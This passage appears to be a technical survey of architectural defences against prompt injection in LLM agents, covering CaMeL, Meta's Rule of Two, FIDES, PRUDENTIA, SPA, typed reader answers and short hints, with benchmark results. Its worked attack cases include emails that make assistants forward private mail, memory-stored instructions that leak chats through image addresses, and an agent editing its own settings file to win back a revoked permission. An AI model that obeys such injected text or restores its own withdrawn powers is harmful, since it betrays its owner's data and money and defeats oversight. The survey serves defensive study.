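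Every doubtful call that the system doesn't refuse outright becomes a question for the owner. Hempel and colleagues' results suggest roughly how many such questions there would be. Their system, Kairos, also has a policy that judges actions by the source of the data, and it holds back any action the policy cannot clear. The agent completed 42.7 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks when Kairos refused all of these actions, and 85.1 percent when a language model decided them case by case. This suggests that about four tasks in ten included at least one action that someone had to judge. A language model can make these judgments, but it then reads untrusted text and can be attacked through it.

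If the owner decides instead, being asked on four tasks in ten is likely to lead to the habit, described earlier, of approving everything. CaMeL's prompts could at least be more informative than those of most systems, because the interpreter tracks which argument caused the problem and where it came from. For example, a prompt could show that the payee's account number comes from an email by an unknown sender.

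### What the guarantee covers

When CaMeL works as designed, untrusted text cannot cause a tool call that is not in the planner's program or supply a value that a policy forbids. These limits hold regardless of how the attack is worded or how often it is tried, so they are stronger than the protection from training or filters.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The owner's request must contain only the owner's words, since the planner would read any attack pasted into it. The tool descriptions must be trustworthy, and every tool must label its results correctly. The planner must also write a program that does what the owner meant, because CaMeL does not protect against misunderstandings, such as deleting the wrong folder. The guarantee also covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that if one CaMeL agent puts an email's text into its instructions to another,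 the second agent treats that text as its user's request.

The interpreter has known gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe one in which it loses track of a value's source. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions a lawsuit. If the email doesn't mention one, the variable never changes, and the interpreter may leave it labelled as trusted even though its value reveals that the email doesn't mention a lawsuit. Repeated attempts can also leak information, because private data may affect whether a policy blocked the last attempt. Better engineering could close both gaps.

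Branches are harder to deal with. Suppose the program pays a bill immediately if the email marks it as urgent, and at the end of the month otherwise. The sender can then choose when the payment goes out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a breach of control-flow integrity, since the planner wrote both branches. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs that an injection cannot add a call to a dual-LLM agent, but that a plan that branches on untrusted data can leak information. A cautious planner would limit such branches to actions that a stranger could be allowed to trigger.

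The guarantee doesn't cover false content. An attacker can falsely write that a delivery will be two weeks late, and the reader will summarise the claim accurately. An injection can also make the reader leave out the most important sentence, or report that a contract has no penalty clause when it does. The summary carries the right tags and goes to the right person, so no policy blocks it, and Priya may cancel an order because of it. A stronger reader model reduces such errors but doesn't rule them out.

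The same applies to text that the assistant shows its owner. The owner can do everything the assistant can, and no interpreter checks what the owner does after reading a summary. In 2023 Willison described an injected message that encodes private data as a string of meaningless characters and tells the owner to paste it into a website in return for a funny picture. Willison is usually sceptical of using models to detect attacks, but he thought one might be useful here to warn the owner about suspicious requests to copy and paste, because a false alarm would take only a moment of the owner's attention.

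## The Rule of Two and FIDES: withdrawing powers once an agent has read untrusted content

CaMeL's planner cannot carry out a to-do list in an email, because it never reads the email. A designer can instead let a single agent read the email and take away some of the agent's powers when it does. The agent can then summarise the email and reason about it, but it can no longer take actions such as sending money.

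### Meta's Rule of Two

The simplest version is a guideline for developers, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Within one session, meaning one context window, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- A: it can process untrusted input
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state (alter something outside itself) or communicate externally

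If a task needs all three and the agent cannot restart with an empty context, the agent must have supervision, either from a person or through some other reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably.

The main example is an assistant called Email-Bot. A spam message tells it to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The theft requires all three properties, because Email-Bot has to read the spam, open the private mail and send a message. Removing any one of them stops it:

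| Properties kept | Email-Bot | Another of Meta's examples |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | A coding agent for internal systems that filters its data sources by author |
| A and C | Has no sensitive data, for example because it runs in a test environment | A research assistant that browses in a sandbox without the user's logins |
| A and B | Sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant that asks before it books or pays |

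Each version has a drawback. An Email-Bot that reads only friends' mail misses most invoices, and a friend may still forward a stranger's message. An Email-Bot without access to private data can't manage a real inbox. The version that asks a person to check drafts is closest to the original product, but it can still send mail. Meta counts property C as absent because somebody approves each message, so the protection depends on that person's attention. Meta itself lists a user blindly confirming a warning as a weakness.

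An agent may also switch combinations during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with A and C and browses the internet, then loses the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The switch goes only one way because the context may still contain an instruction from a web page. Meta omits the details, but the general test is whether an attack could still get from untrusted input through private data to an outside action.

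### Untrusted input with the power to change things

The strict rule forbids any component from combining untrusted input with a consequential capability. Two of the three pairs satisfy it, provided the missing property is really missing. The third pair, A and C, breaks the rule because the agent reads untrusted text and can change things, even though it has no private data.

Two days after the rule appeared, Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram marked this pair as "safe" even though it "can still produce harmful results". He also regretted that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. One of the rule's developers accepted the criticism and said the company had changed the diagram.

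If an agent tidies a shared folder that contains nothing secret, an injected instruction could still make it delete everything. One could reply that the folder is a "sensitive system", so the agent has all three properties and needs supervision. If "sensitive" covers anything that could be harmed by a change, agents with only A and C are nearly harmless, but few useful agents qualify. If it covers only secrets and critical systems, more agents qualify, and Willison's objection applies to them. The research assistant in the table falls in between. It can fill in forms and send requests to any web address, so an attacker could use it to send spam, but not from the user's accounts.

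Meta presents the rule as a way to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and as a supplement to least privilege. It does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false information in its answers. Some agents that people want will not fit the rule, such as one that runs in the background with nobody there to approve its actions.

### FIDES: labels that decide which calls may run

Under the Rule of Two, a developer decides in advance which powers a session will have. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, determines them during the session, one tool call at a time. It attaches two labels to every piece of data (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). The integrity label is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

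A text that draws on several sources is labeled with the restrictions of all of them. It is untrusted if any source is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The agent's context has the combined labels of everything in it. The model's next output inherits those labels, because the system cannot tell which part of the context influenced the model.

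Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- *Consequential actions:* a call that changes something may run only if the decision to make it, and its arguments, came from trusted data.
- *Confidentiality:* a call may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read them.

The confidentiality policy alone would not stop an injection from triggering a message, but it would limit what the message could reveal and to whom. Under the policy on consequential actions, reading a stranger's email makes the agent's context untrusted, and the program then blocks any later payment or deletion. Biba's low-water mark policy restricted programs in the same way in 1977, and FIDES shares its drawback: reading one untrusted item can leave the agent unable to finish its job.

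### Hidden variables, and one request traced

FIDES delays this loss by hiding untrusted results in variables, as the Dual LLM pattern does. It hides a result only if showing it would change the context's label, so the planner can still read trusted fields, such as a sender's address that the mail server has verified. The planner can pass a variable to a tool or to the reader. Unlike CaMeL's planner, it can also open the variable, which lowers the context's label.

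Suppose the owner asks the assistant to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to add the meeting to the calendar. One email proposes Friday at 3 p.m. with Alice and Charlie.

1. The planner requests the emails. FIDES stores their untrusted text in a variable, and the context stays trusted.
2. The planner asks the reader whether the emails contain a meeting request and allows only yes or no as an answer. FIDES stores the answer in a second variable.
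3. The planner opens the second variable and sees "yes".
4. The planner asks the reader for the date, time and participants, which FIDES stores in a third variable.
5. The planner requests a calendar entry with the contents of the third variable. The program checks the labels and runs the call.

A strict policy would refuse step 5 because the "yes" came from untrusted mail. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy that accepts such an answer, since a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection.

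If the planner had opened the emails directly in step 3, the whole context would have become untrusted. An email might then have caused the model to try to forward private mail to an attacker, but the program would have blocked the call. It would also have blocked the calendar entry, even if every email was genuine.

The attacker can still send a false meeting request and choose its details. A policy could also require the details to be trusted, but then the assistant would need approval to add any meeting proposed by email.

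The labels also miss some leaks, because FIDES tracks data that the agent copies into a call but not what an observer could infer from which calls it makes. If the agent contacts one supplier when a secret figure is high and another when it is low, either supplier may learn something about the figure. To prevent this, FIDES would have to block almost every outside call after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

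### What the label checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table compares each agent's utility without an attack:

| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Label checks without hidden variables | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hidden variables recovered part of the loss in every category except travel, where many tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables correctly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

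Many of the failures were by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Opening the file makes the context untrusted, so the program blocks the payment. In more than four in ten banking and Slack tasks, the correct actions depend on what the agent reads, compared with one in twenty workspace tasks. In other cases the model lost its powers unnecessarily. For example, it requested a list of Slack channels when the user had already named the channel, and the list made its context untrusted.

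No attack succeeded against FIDES with the checks on, while 152 succeeded against the undefended agent. With the checks off, 21 succeeded because the planner could open a malicious email and keep all its tools.

The test favoured FIDES in some ways. Costa and colleagues marked a type of field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. A company that labels its own data has no list of the attacks it will face. Costa and colleagues also did not count attacks that only altered a text without changing the agent's actions or revealing private data. The tested policies did not check the arguments of tool calls, so a false account number in a hidden variable could probably have reached the payment tool.

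### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

The system can ask the owner to approve a refused call, so a refusal need not end the task. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that earlier tests made label checks look worse than they are. Those tests compared a protected agent that could never ask for help with an unprotected one that could act freely. Many products already ask the user before every consequential action. Label checks could reduce these interruptions, because the agent would need approval only for calls the policy does not clear.

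They propose two measures. The *human-in-the-loop load* is the total number of approvals that an agent needs across the tasks it completes. The *task completion rate at k* sets a limit on approvals per task:

TCR@*k* = (tasks completed with at most *k* approvals) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes alone. With no limit on *k*, the measure is the same as ordinary utility.

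Kolluri and colleagues then modified FIDES to need fewer approvals and called the result PRUDENTIA. Its planner receives the policy for each tool and the current label of its context. Before opening a variable, it has to state why it needs to and which calls it plans to make next. It can also ask the owner to *endorse* a text, which changes the text's label to "trusted". If an email lists ten jobs that each need a sensitive tool, the owner can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

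With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were:

| Agent | Completed without approval | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Label checks without hidden variables | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA therefore needed help on only about 7 percent of the tasks. Hempel and colleagues' results suggested that Kairos needed it on about four in ten, although under different policies. The improvement depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5 percent of tasks alone, compared with 50.3 percent for FIDES. PRUDENTIA also uses far more input tokens, about 32,000 for a banking task with o4-mini compared with 5,400 for FIDES, though caching reduces the extra cost.

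PRUDENTIA also stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark for agents that use simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, and needed no approvals. In these tasks, the user only wanted to upvote a post or add a comment, so the agent could ignore what strangers had written. The result provides little evidence of how PRUDENTIA would perform when the agent has to read a page to decide what to do.

Both measures count how often the system prompts a person, and neither accounts for wrong answers. A wrong answer does more harm when the owner is endorsing content than when they are approving a single action. An owner who approves a payment can check the payee and the amount. An owner who endorses a long email has to notice any malicious sentence in it, and the agent then reads the email with all its powers intact. Approving ten actions separately is more tiring than endorsing one email, but each mistaken approval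 allows only one action.

### When the text outlives the session

The Rule of Two applies to a single session, but many agents keep notes for later sessions. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice and remember its details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user says to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the agent starts Tuesday with a clean context and treats its own notes as trusted, it can pay the attacker without reading any new untrusted text.

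In their system, also called SPA, every stored result keeps its labels. On Tuesday the planner receives a description such as "Acme invoice details", but not the details themselves. It writes a complete plan before any tool runs, as CaMeL's planner does, and a program checks the labels throughout the plan. If the program finds a forbidden flow, the request fails. The planner cannot try again, so an attacker cannot use the program's feedback to steer a revised plan.

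Under one of AgentDojo's stock attacks, the label checks reduced attack success to 0 percent and utility from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. Girrens and Wang built a second version of the benchmark in which later requests reuse earlier results. On that version, attack success was 0.2 percent and utility fell from 62.5 to 35.3 percent. The starting figures for utility already reflect any loss from planning in advance, so the drops are due to the label checks alone.

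Most of the loss came from plans that passed outside data to a sensitive action, such as a payment for the amount stated on an invoice. SPA rejects these plans, but the policies in the FIDES tests did not check arguments. This probably explains part of the difference in loss between the two systems, and suggests that FIDES would complete fewer tasks under policies that also protected the account number.

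### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys strangers

All these tests used fixed attacks. A proof can also cover untried attacks, but it needs a definition of a successful attack. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, one of two papers that Dongol published in November 2026, starts from the problem that useful agents disclose private data on purpose. For instance, an assistant may be supposed to send its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. A rule that private data must never affect what outsiders see would forbid this.

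The paper compares the real agent with the reference agent from the Bob's invoice example, under the same restrictions. The reference agent never obeys untrusted text. An injection adds a leak if it lets the attacker tell apart two possible values of some private data that no email to the reference agent could have let them tell apart. An injected instruction that makes the assistant send the calendar adds no leak, because an honest meeting request would have had the same result, but one that makes it include a password-reset code does add a leak, because the reference agent never sends the code.

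This definition can be too lenient. Suppose an assistant tells anyone who guesses a secret number whether the guess is right, and an injection makes it reveal the number outright. The definition allows this because, for any two numbers, some guess would distinguish them, even though an honest outsider might need thousands of guesses to find the secret. The paper therefore also defines a stricter version, in which the reference agent's input must not depend on the secret.

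When the agent first reads untrusted content, a monitor (the program that allows or refuses every read and call) permanently revokes every tool an injection could use. The main result, called the fence theorem, is that under the paper's assumptions, no injection can then add a leak, whatever the plan or the attacker's wording.

The context contains no injected instruction until the first untrusted read. After that, every injected call needs a revoked tool, so the monitor refuses the call and nothing changes outside the agent. The reference agent can wait meanwhile, and then both agents take the same next step in the plan. An attacker who sees only the successful calls sees the same thing from both. The proof is computer-checked and also holds under the stricter definition.

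The assumptions exclude many real agents:

- A trusted program must carry out a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. Email-Bot and FIDES choose their actions one at a time, so the theorem does not cover them, although the fence resembles FIDES's policy on consequential actions.
- Every read and call must go through the monitor, and the attacker must not see refused calls or the exact timing of each step.
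- The attacker must not be able to write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts strangers' invitations is not a trusted source.
- Each injected instruction may trigger only a single call. The model also may not decide whether to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's earlier answers.
- A tool's reply may not depend on the agent's query, which rules out a search engine run by the attacker.

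The theorem also does not measure usefulness. A monitor that refuses every call passes the test, because the reference agent cannot make any calls either. In a 2025 GitHub attack, a stranger's comment on a public project made an agent publish private data in a pull request (a proposed change to the project's files). The fence would have stopped this attack, but it would also have blocked a pull request that the user wanted.

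### When to withdraw a power, and when to return it

When an agent locks its sending tool affects what an injection can leak. If the agent reads a malicious email, then a secret, and only then locks the tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret just before the lock. Locking the tool between the email and the secret protects the secret, but the injection can still make the agent send any private data it already had in memory. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, only a lock before the first untrusted read prevents every leak of this kind that an injection could add.

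Meta's switch from browsing to internal systems removes the agent's ability to communicate after it has read untrusted pages. By the same reasoning, the switch is safe only if the agent has nothing private to reveal while it browses. Private information includes the user's own request, which may mention a medical problem or a planned purchase.

Restoring a withdrawn tool is also risky. If the agent gets its sending tool back when it starts a new day's report, while yesterday's malicious email is still in its context, the injection can make it send the report. A fresh session prevents this only if it clears everything. In the 2024 SpAIware attack, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's messages, and loading the image sent them to the attacker. Withdrawing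 tools works against this kind of attack if the system treats its own memory as untrusted content, much as SPA keeps the labels on stored results.

The table gives the verdicts of *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* on added leaks and those of Dongol's companion paper on added actions:

| Design | Can an injection add a leak? | Can it add an action? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke tools at the first untrusted read | No | No |
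| Lock tools after the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Return tools while the old email is in the context | Yes | Yes |
| Return tools only in a fresh session | No | No |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends before reading | No | No |
| Allow one message, still unsent when the agent reads | Yes | Yes |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Yes | Yes |
| Allow only one fixed web address | Not in the two attacks modelled | Yes |
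| Approve the use of a tool | Yes | Yes |
| Approve the exact call | Only through timing | No |
| Dual LLM without tags | Yes | No |
| Dual LLM with tags | No, if refusals stay hidden | No |

Most of these verdicts come from small models of each design, and some cover only particular attacks, so they are more useful for finding weaknesses than for certifying a product. For example, fixing the web address prevents an injection from attaching a secret to it. But another injection could make the agent request the permitted address if a secret is 0 and a forbidden one otherwise. An attacker who can see whether the request arrives then learns whether the secret is 0.

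How much an approval protects depends on what the system records. Suppose Alice approves a reply, and the system records only that the sending tool may run once. An injected call can use this approval first to send private data, and the monitor will then refuse Alice's own reply. If the system records the exact message, an injected call succeeds only if it sends the text Alice approved. An attacker who can time each step could still learn something, because the reply goes out slightly early if the private data match the approved text.

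For dual-LLM agents, the result depends on whether the reader's answer is tagged. In the paper's example, the reader receives both the owner's private notes and a stranger's email, and drafts a reply. Without tags, an injection can make the reader quote the notes, and the plan then sends them. With tags like CaMeL's, the monitor blocks any message based on the notes, which prevents this leak but also stops the legitimate reply. Tags don't prevent the leak through branches described earlier. A plan that sends 1 or 0 depending on the reader's answer passes the check, but the choice can reveal one bit of the notes.

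### Harmful actions that reveal nothing

An attacker may want money instead of information, so Dongol's companion paper compares what the two agents do, using the test described earlier for Bob's invoice.

The paper applies this test to an AgentDojo banking task in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. The extra payment reveals nothing private, so it passes the test for leaks, but the reference agent never makes a second payment. Revoking the payment tool when the agent opens the bill stops the theft, but it also stops the payment of the bill itself. A list of the user's known billers lets the agent pay the bill and blocks the attacker's account, but an injection can still make the agent pay a listed biller a second time. To prevent that, the payment program would have to record that the bill has been paid, as in the invoice system based on Clark and Wilson's rules.

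A monitor also has to prevent the agent from restoring its own powers. In the GitHub Copilot case described earlier, revoking the permission to run commands would not have helped on its own, because the agent could still edit its settings file and get the permission back. The monitor also has to block edits to that file, or the file has to be kept where the agent can't change it.

In other attacks the action looks normal and only its content is harmful. In EchoLeak, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot put the user's data into the web address of an image in its answer. A harmless email could also have led Copilot to load an image, so the test for actions misses this attack, but the test for leaks catches it.

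An agent can pass both tests and still be unsafe, because each test may rely on a different run of the reference agent. Suppose a support desk lets a model decide whether an email contains a customer's secret credential. The attacker writes "you have verified me", and the model accepts this for every customer. An honest customer would have received the same reply, so the desk passes the test for actions. The reference agent also confirms correct guesses, so the desk passes the test for leaks. But no single email could have unlocked two different customers' records through the reference agent. Dongol therefore adds a stronger test, which the support desk fails, requiring the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both the leak and the actions.

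This weakness appeared in Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protect accounts with prompts. The input "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts that used 36 different access codes. Revoking the reply tool after the support desk reads an email would stop the attack, but no customer would get an answer. It would be better to have the model only extract the credential from the email and let ordinary code compare it with the one on file.

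## Limiting what the reader may tell the planner: typed answers and short hints

Extracting a credential and checking it in ordinary code works when the system needs one value that it can verify, but many tasks need more. An agent that repairs software needs the description of the fault in a stranger's bug report, and an assistant that arranges a meeting needs the times the other person proposed. Without this information, the planner has to guess. A designer can let the reader answer the planner but restrict the answer. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have tried two restrictions, one on the form of the answer and one on its length.

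### Free-text summaries

The loosest arrangement lets the reader send the planner a summary in its own words. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing the security of multi-agent systems, includes a defence of this kind. Every tool result goes first to a reader that has no tools, and the planner receives the reader's summary instead of the original. The reader's instructions are to summarise the facts, copy only short items such as file names and numbers, describe any embedded commands in neutral words, and add a warning if the content looks suspicious.

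Hagag and colleagues call this defence "dual-LLM", but Willison's Dual LLM pattern would hide the summary from the planner. ORBIT's version keeps the original text away from the tools but still gives the planner a summary that can contain any sentence.

| Threat tested in ORBIT | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| User asks a browsing agent to do harm (Qwen3-235B) | 36% | 9% |
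| User asks coding agents for malware (GPT-4o) | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| One coding agent works for the attacker (GPT-5.4) | 72% | 48% |
| Two coding agents collude (GPT-5.4) | 30% | 24% |

Hagag and colleagues mark only the first of these differences as statistically significant. None of the four tests measures protection against hidden instructions. In the first two, the user makes the harmful request, and in the other two, the attacker's orders are in the agents' own prompts, where a summary of tool results cannot remove them. ORBIT can also run injection attacks, but the published experiments do not include any.

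The drawback of the summaries is clearer. When there was no attack, they lowered the share of coding issues that the agents resolved by 9.2 percentage points, because they left out details the planner needed. None of the other three defences in the comparison detectably lowered this share.

There is more direct evidence that a reader will relay an attack. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) added a note to bug reports telling the reader to copy a certain line to the planner word for word. The reader had instructions to pass on only facts from the report, but it copied the line every time. In Alhindi's accounts department, agents that could send each other text also passed along a planted note, in more than half the runs.

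Requiring a structured answer gives only limited protection. In *AgentSys* (2026), a short-lived worker reads each tool result and returns a JSON object, a set of named fields, which the main agent accepts only if it parses. This keeps the raw text from accumulating in the main agent's context, but a field can contain a malicious sentence and the object will still parse. *AgentSys* restricts failure reports more tightly. If the worker cannot find the information, it returns one of a fixed set of error types, so an attacker cannot write the error message.

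### Numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same strictness to every answer. The reader may return only four types of value: a whole number, a decimal number, true or false, or a choice from a list the developer wrote beforehand. None of these can contain a sentence written by the attacker. The reader can still store free text in a variable the planner cannot read, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

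An ordinary program checks each answer before the planner receives it. If the allowed range or list is narrow enough, this program can satisfy Clark and Wilson's rule C5, which requires safe handling of every possible input. The reader may return several values at once, but Jacob and colleagues keep lists of numbers short. A long list could spell out a message in character codes (72, 101, 108, 112 is "Help"), and a language model might decode it. A single very large number could also encode a message, so the developer should set a range too.

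Two of the three agents built this way handle shopping and scheduling. The shopping agent's reader turns each customer review into two numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The scheduling agent's reader turns an email into a list of proposed time slots. The planner compares these slots with the owner's calendar, which the reader cannot open. The meeting description goes into the calendar entry without passing through the planner.

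The third agent repairs bugs, and here the restriction is much harder to live with:

1. The reader receives the bug report and a copy of the project that it can search but not change. It looks for the faulty code.
2. It returns the number of a file in a sorted list of the project's files, and the numbers of the lines it thinks are wrong, for example file 212, lines 40 and 41.
3. A short program checks that these are numbers in the agreed format. It adds fixed settings, such as the command that runs the project's tests and the maximum size of a repair.
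4. The planner looks up file 212, reads the code around those lines, writes a repair and runs the tests. If they fail, it tries again.

The reader may also record its evidence, but only human auditors see it. An instruction in the bug report to create an extra file therefore never reaches the component that can create files.

| Agent and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed answers | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed answers |
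|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug repair (Claude Sonnet 4) | 49.7% | 14.6% | 94.3% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing, because a few numbers or time slots contain nearly everything the planner needs. The repair agent lost more than two thirds of its successes. A location shows the planner where to look but not what the program should have done. If a user reports that an invoice shows the wrong date for customers in Japan, the line that prints the date may look correct to a planner that hasn't seen the report. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to this missing context and acknowledge that it can be hard to find a set of answers that keeps an agent useful.

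The zero success rates follow from the design, but they apply to particular attacks. The attack on the shopping agent was an instruction to leave the product's page, which the planner never saw. Another attack could try to make the reader return low scores for a competitor's product. Jacob and colleagues do not count such deception as prompt injection. Their example is a trading agent that follows social media, which an attacker could mislead by posting many negative comments about a stock.

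The repair agent's design protects against a malicious bug report only if the planner can also trust the project files it opens. Although a line number cannot contain an instruction, a hijacked reader could use one to send the planner to a malicious comment that a stranger had earlier placed in the code.

### Letting the planner choose the question

In these three agents, the developer decides in advance what the reader may report. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing agent whose planner decides this as it works. The agent sees a web page with the untrusted parts, such as reviews and comments, replaced by labelled blanks. To learn something from a blank, the planner asks a question and specifies the type of answer: true or false, a number, a date or a choice from a list. Since the planner has read nothing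 untrusted, an attacker cannot influence the wording of the question or the list.

The researchers tested this on ten websites they had built, with ten tasks on each. Half of the tasks required information from the hidden parts of the page. Three models completed about as many tasks as they did with the whole page visible. The median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high, though about 15 percent of tasks became cheaper, probably because the page was less cluttered. In a separate test, none of the attacks succeeded.

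Choosing the question when it is needed is less rigid than using a fixed format. But the tasks seem to suit typed answers. One task is to find how much the user sent to a certain person on Tuesday, which needs only a number. On a copy of GitLab, a site for software projects, task completion fell slightly, and it recovered fully only when the reader could return text that the user had approved. The method also relies on someone correctly labelling the untrusted parts of each page.

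Typed answers could make CaMeL more flexible too. Jacob and colleagues suggest letting the reader report problems to CaMeL's planner in one of the permitted types, so the planner could revise its program after learning, say, that a document contained no address.

### Counting what an attacker can convey

If the reader can send *N* different messages, each message carries at most log₂ *N* bits. This limits how much an attacker who controls the reader can convey to the planner.

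| What the reader may return | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 2 | 1 |
| A choice from a list of eight | 8 | 3 |
| Ten true-or-false answers | 1,024 | 10 |
| One of 4,000 files and one of 1,000 lines | 4 million | about 22 |
| A 64-bit whole number | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64 |
| 100 printable characters | 95¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁹⁸ | about 657 |

The figure in the last row is based on the 95 printable ASCII characters, each of which can carry up to log₂ 95, or about 6.57, bits. The figure is an upper limit because most strings of these characters are gibberish, but they include every English sentence that fits within the length limit.

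If the reader can give only a small number of possible answers, a developer can examine every case. Ten true-or-false answers give up to 1,024 paths through the agent's program, and a test can run them all to confirm that none leads to a forbidden action. Text of 100 characters has too many possible values to test this way.

In *L3M* (a system for running agents), Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a reader that checks whether a bug report concerns a certain part of a program. The reader may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and any other reply, a failure or a timeout counts as "unclear". This limits the report's influence to at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per question. The bits have to be counted over the whole task, because twenty such questions allow about 3.5 billion combinations of answers. The limit also assumes that the planner learns nothing from how long the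 reader took, since a delay can carry information too.

However, the number of bits in an answer is a poor measure of the harm it can do. Ten 64-bit numbers carry 640 bits, nearly as many as 100 characters, but they are much less likely to persuade a model. A single bit can be enough to steal money if the email assistant asks its reader "is this invoice genuine?" and pays whenever the answer is yes, because an attacker needs to control only that answer. Similarly, Eisenach and colleagues note that "a wrong no is still wrong", and an attacker could use one from the reader in *L3M* to get a serious bug report ignored.

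The attacker cannot add an action but can choose among those that the answers trigger, as with the branches in a CaMeL program. The developer therefore has to decide, for each possible answer, whether a stranger could be allowed to give it. A stranger can usually be allowed to give a meeting time, since the other person is supposed to propose one, but not to label an invoice "genuine".

*CapLite* (2026) reduces the choice further by taking the options from the user's request. Before any untrusted text arrives, the planner decides which changes the agent will make. The text can later fill gaps in that plan, but the system accepts a recipient, account or amount only if the user stated it. An attacker can still affect dates, what the agent looks up and its final answer. The drawback is that when a user asks the agent to pay "whatever the bill says", the system would presumably refuse to take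 the amount from the bill.

### Short hints from a reader that follows the work

Typed answers worked poorly for the repair agent because nobody can predict which detail of a bug report will matter. In *Twin Agent*, the other Berkeley design, Hu and colleagues let the reader write free text again but limit it to about a sentence at a time.

The reader sees the untrusted content and everything the planner has done so far. At each step, it works out what it would do next. If the planner already has enough information to make the same choice, the reader sends nothing. Otherwise it sends a hint of at most 100 characters, or 200 in some tests. The idea comes from video compression, which stores only what has changed since the last frame. For example, if the planner has already opened the code for printing dates, the reader could send "The date is a day late for customers in Japan" instead of a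 summary of the whole complaint. That hint would be enough, and it takes fewer than 50 characters.

The system cuts off or blocks longer hints. A separate model then checks each hint for signs of an injection, and the planner's instructions are to treat hints as background information, not orders. The planner otherwise works like an ordinary agent, so a developer doesn't have to design a new set of answers for each task.

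Hu and colleagues tested this on 232 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite with malicious instructions added, on the AgentDojo benchmark, and on 60 customer-management and finance tasks from DecodingTrust-Agent.

| Benchmark and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Planner and reader, no channel | 0% | 0% |
| | Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |
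| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0% |
| | Hints of up to 200 characters | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Hints of up to 100 characters | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| | Hints of up to 100 characters | 93.3% | 3.3% |

The most striking result is for bug repair, where the planner completes no tasks without a channel because it has no information about which bug to repair. With hints, it does as well as an agent that reads the whole report. Typed answers preserved less than a third of the undefended agent's successes on similar tasks, but Jacob and colleagues used an older model, which may explain part of the difference.

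The comparison is somewhat unfair to CaMeL because Hu and colleagues, to save computing time, allowed its planner three attempts at a working program instead of the usual ten. They put CaMeL's published result at about 35 percent, still far below 62.9 percent.

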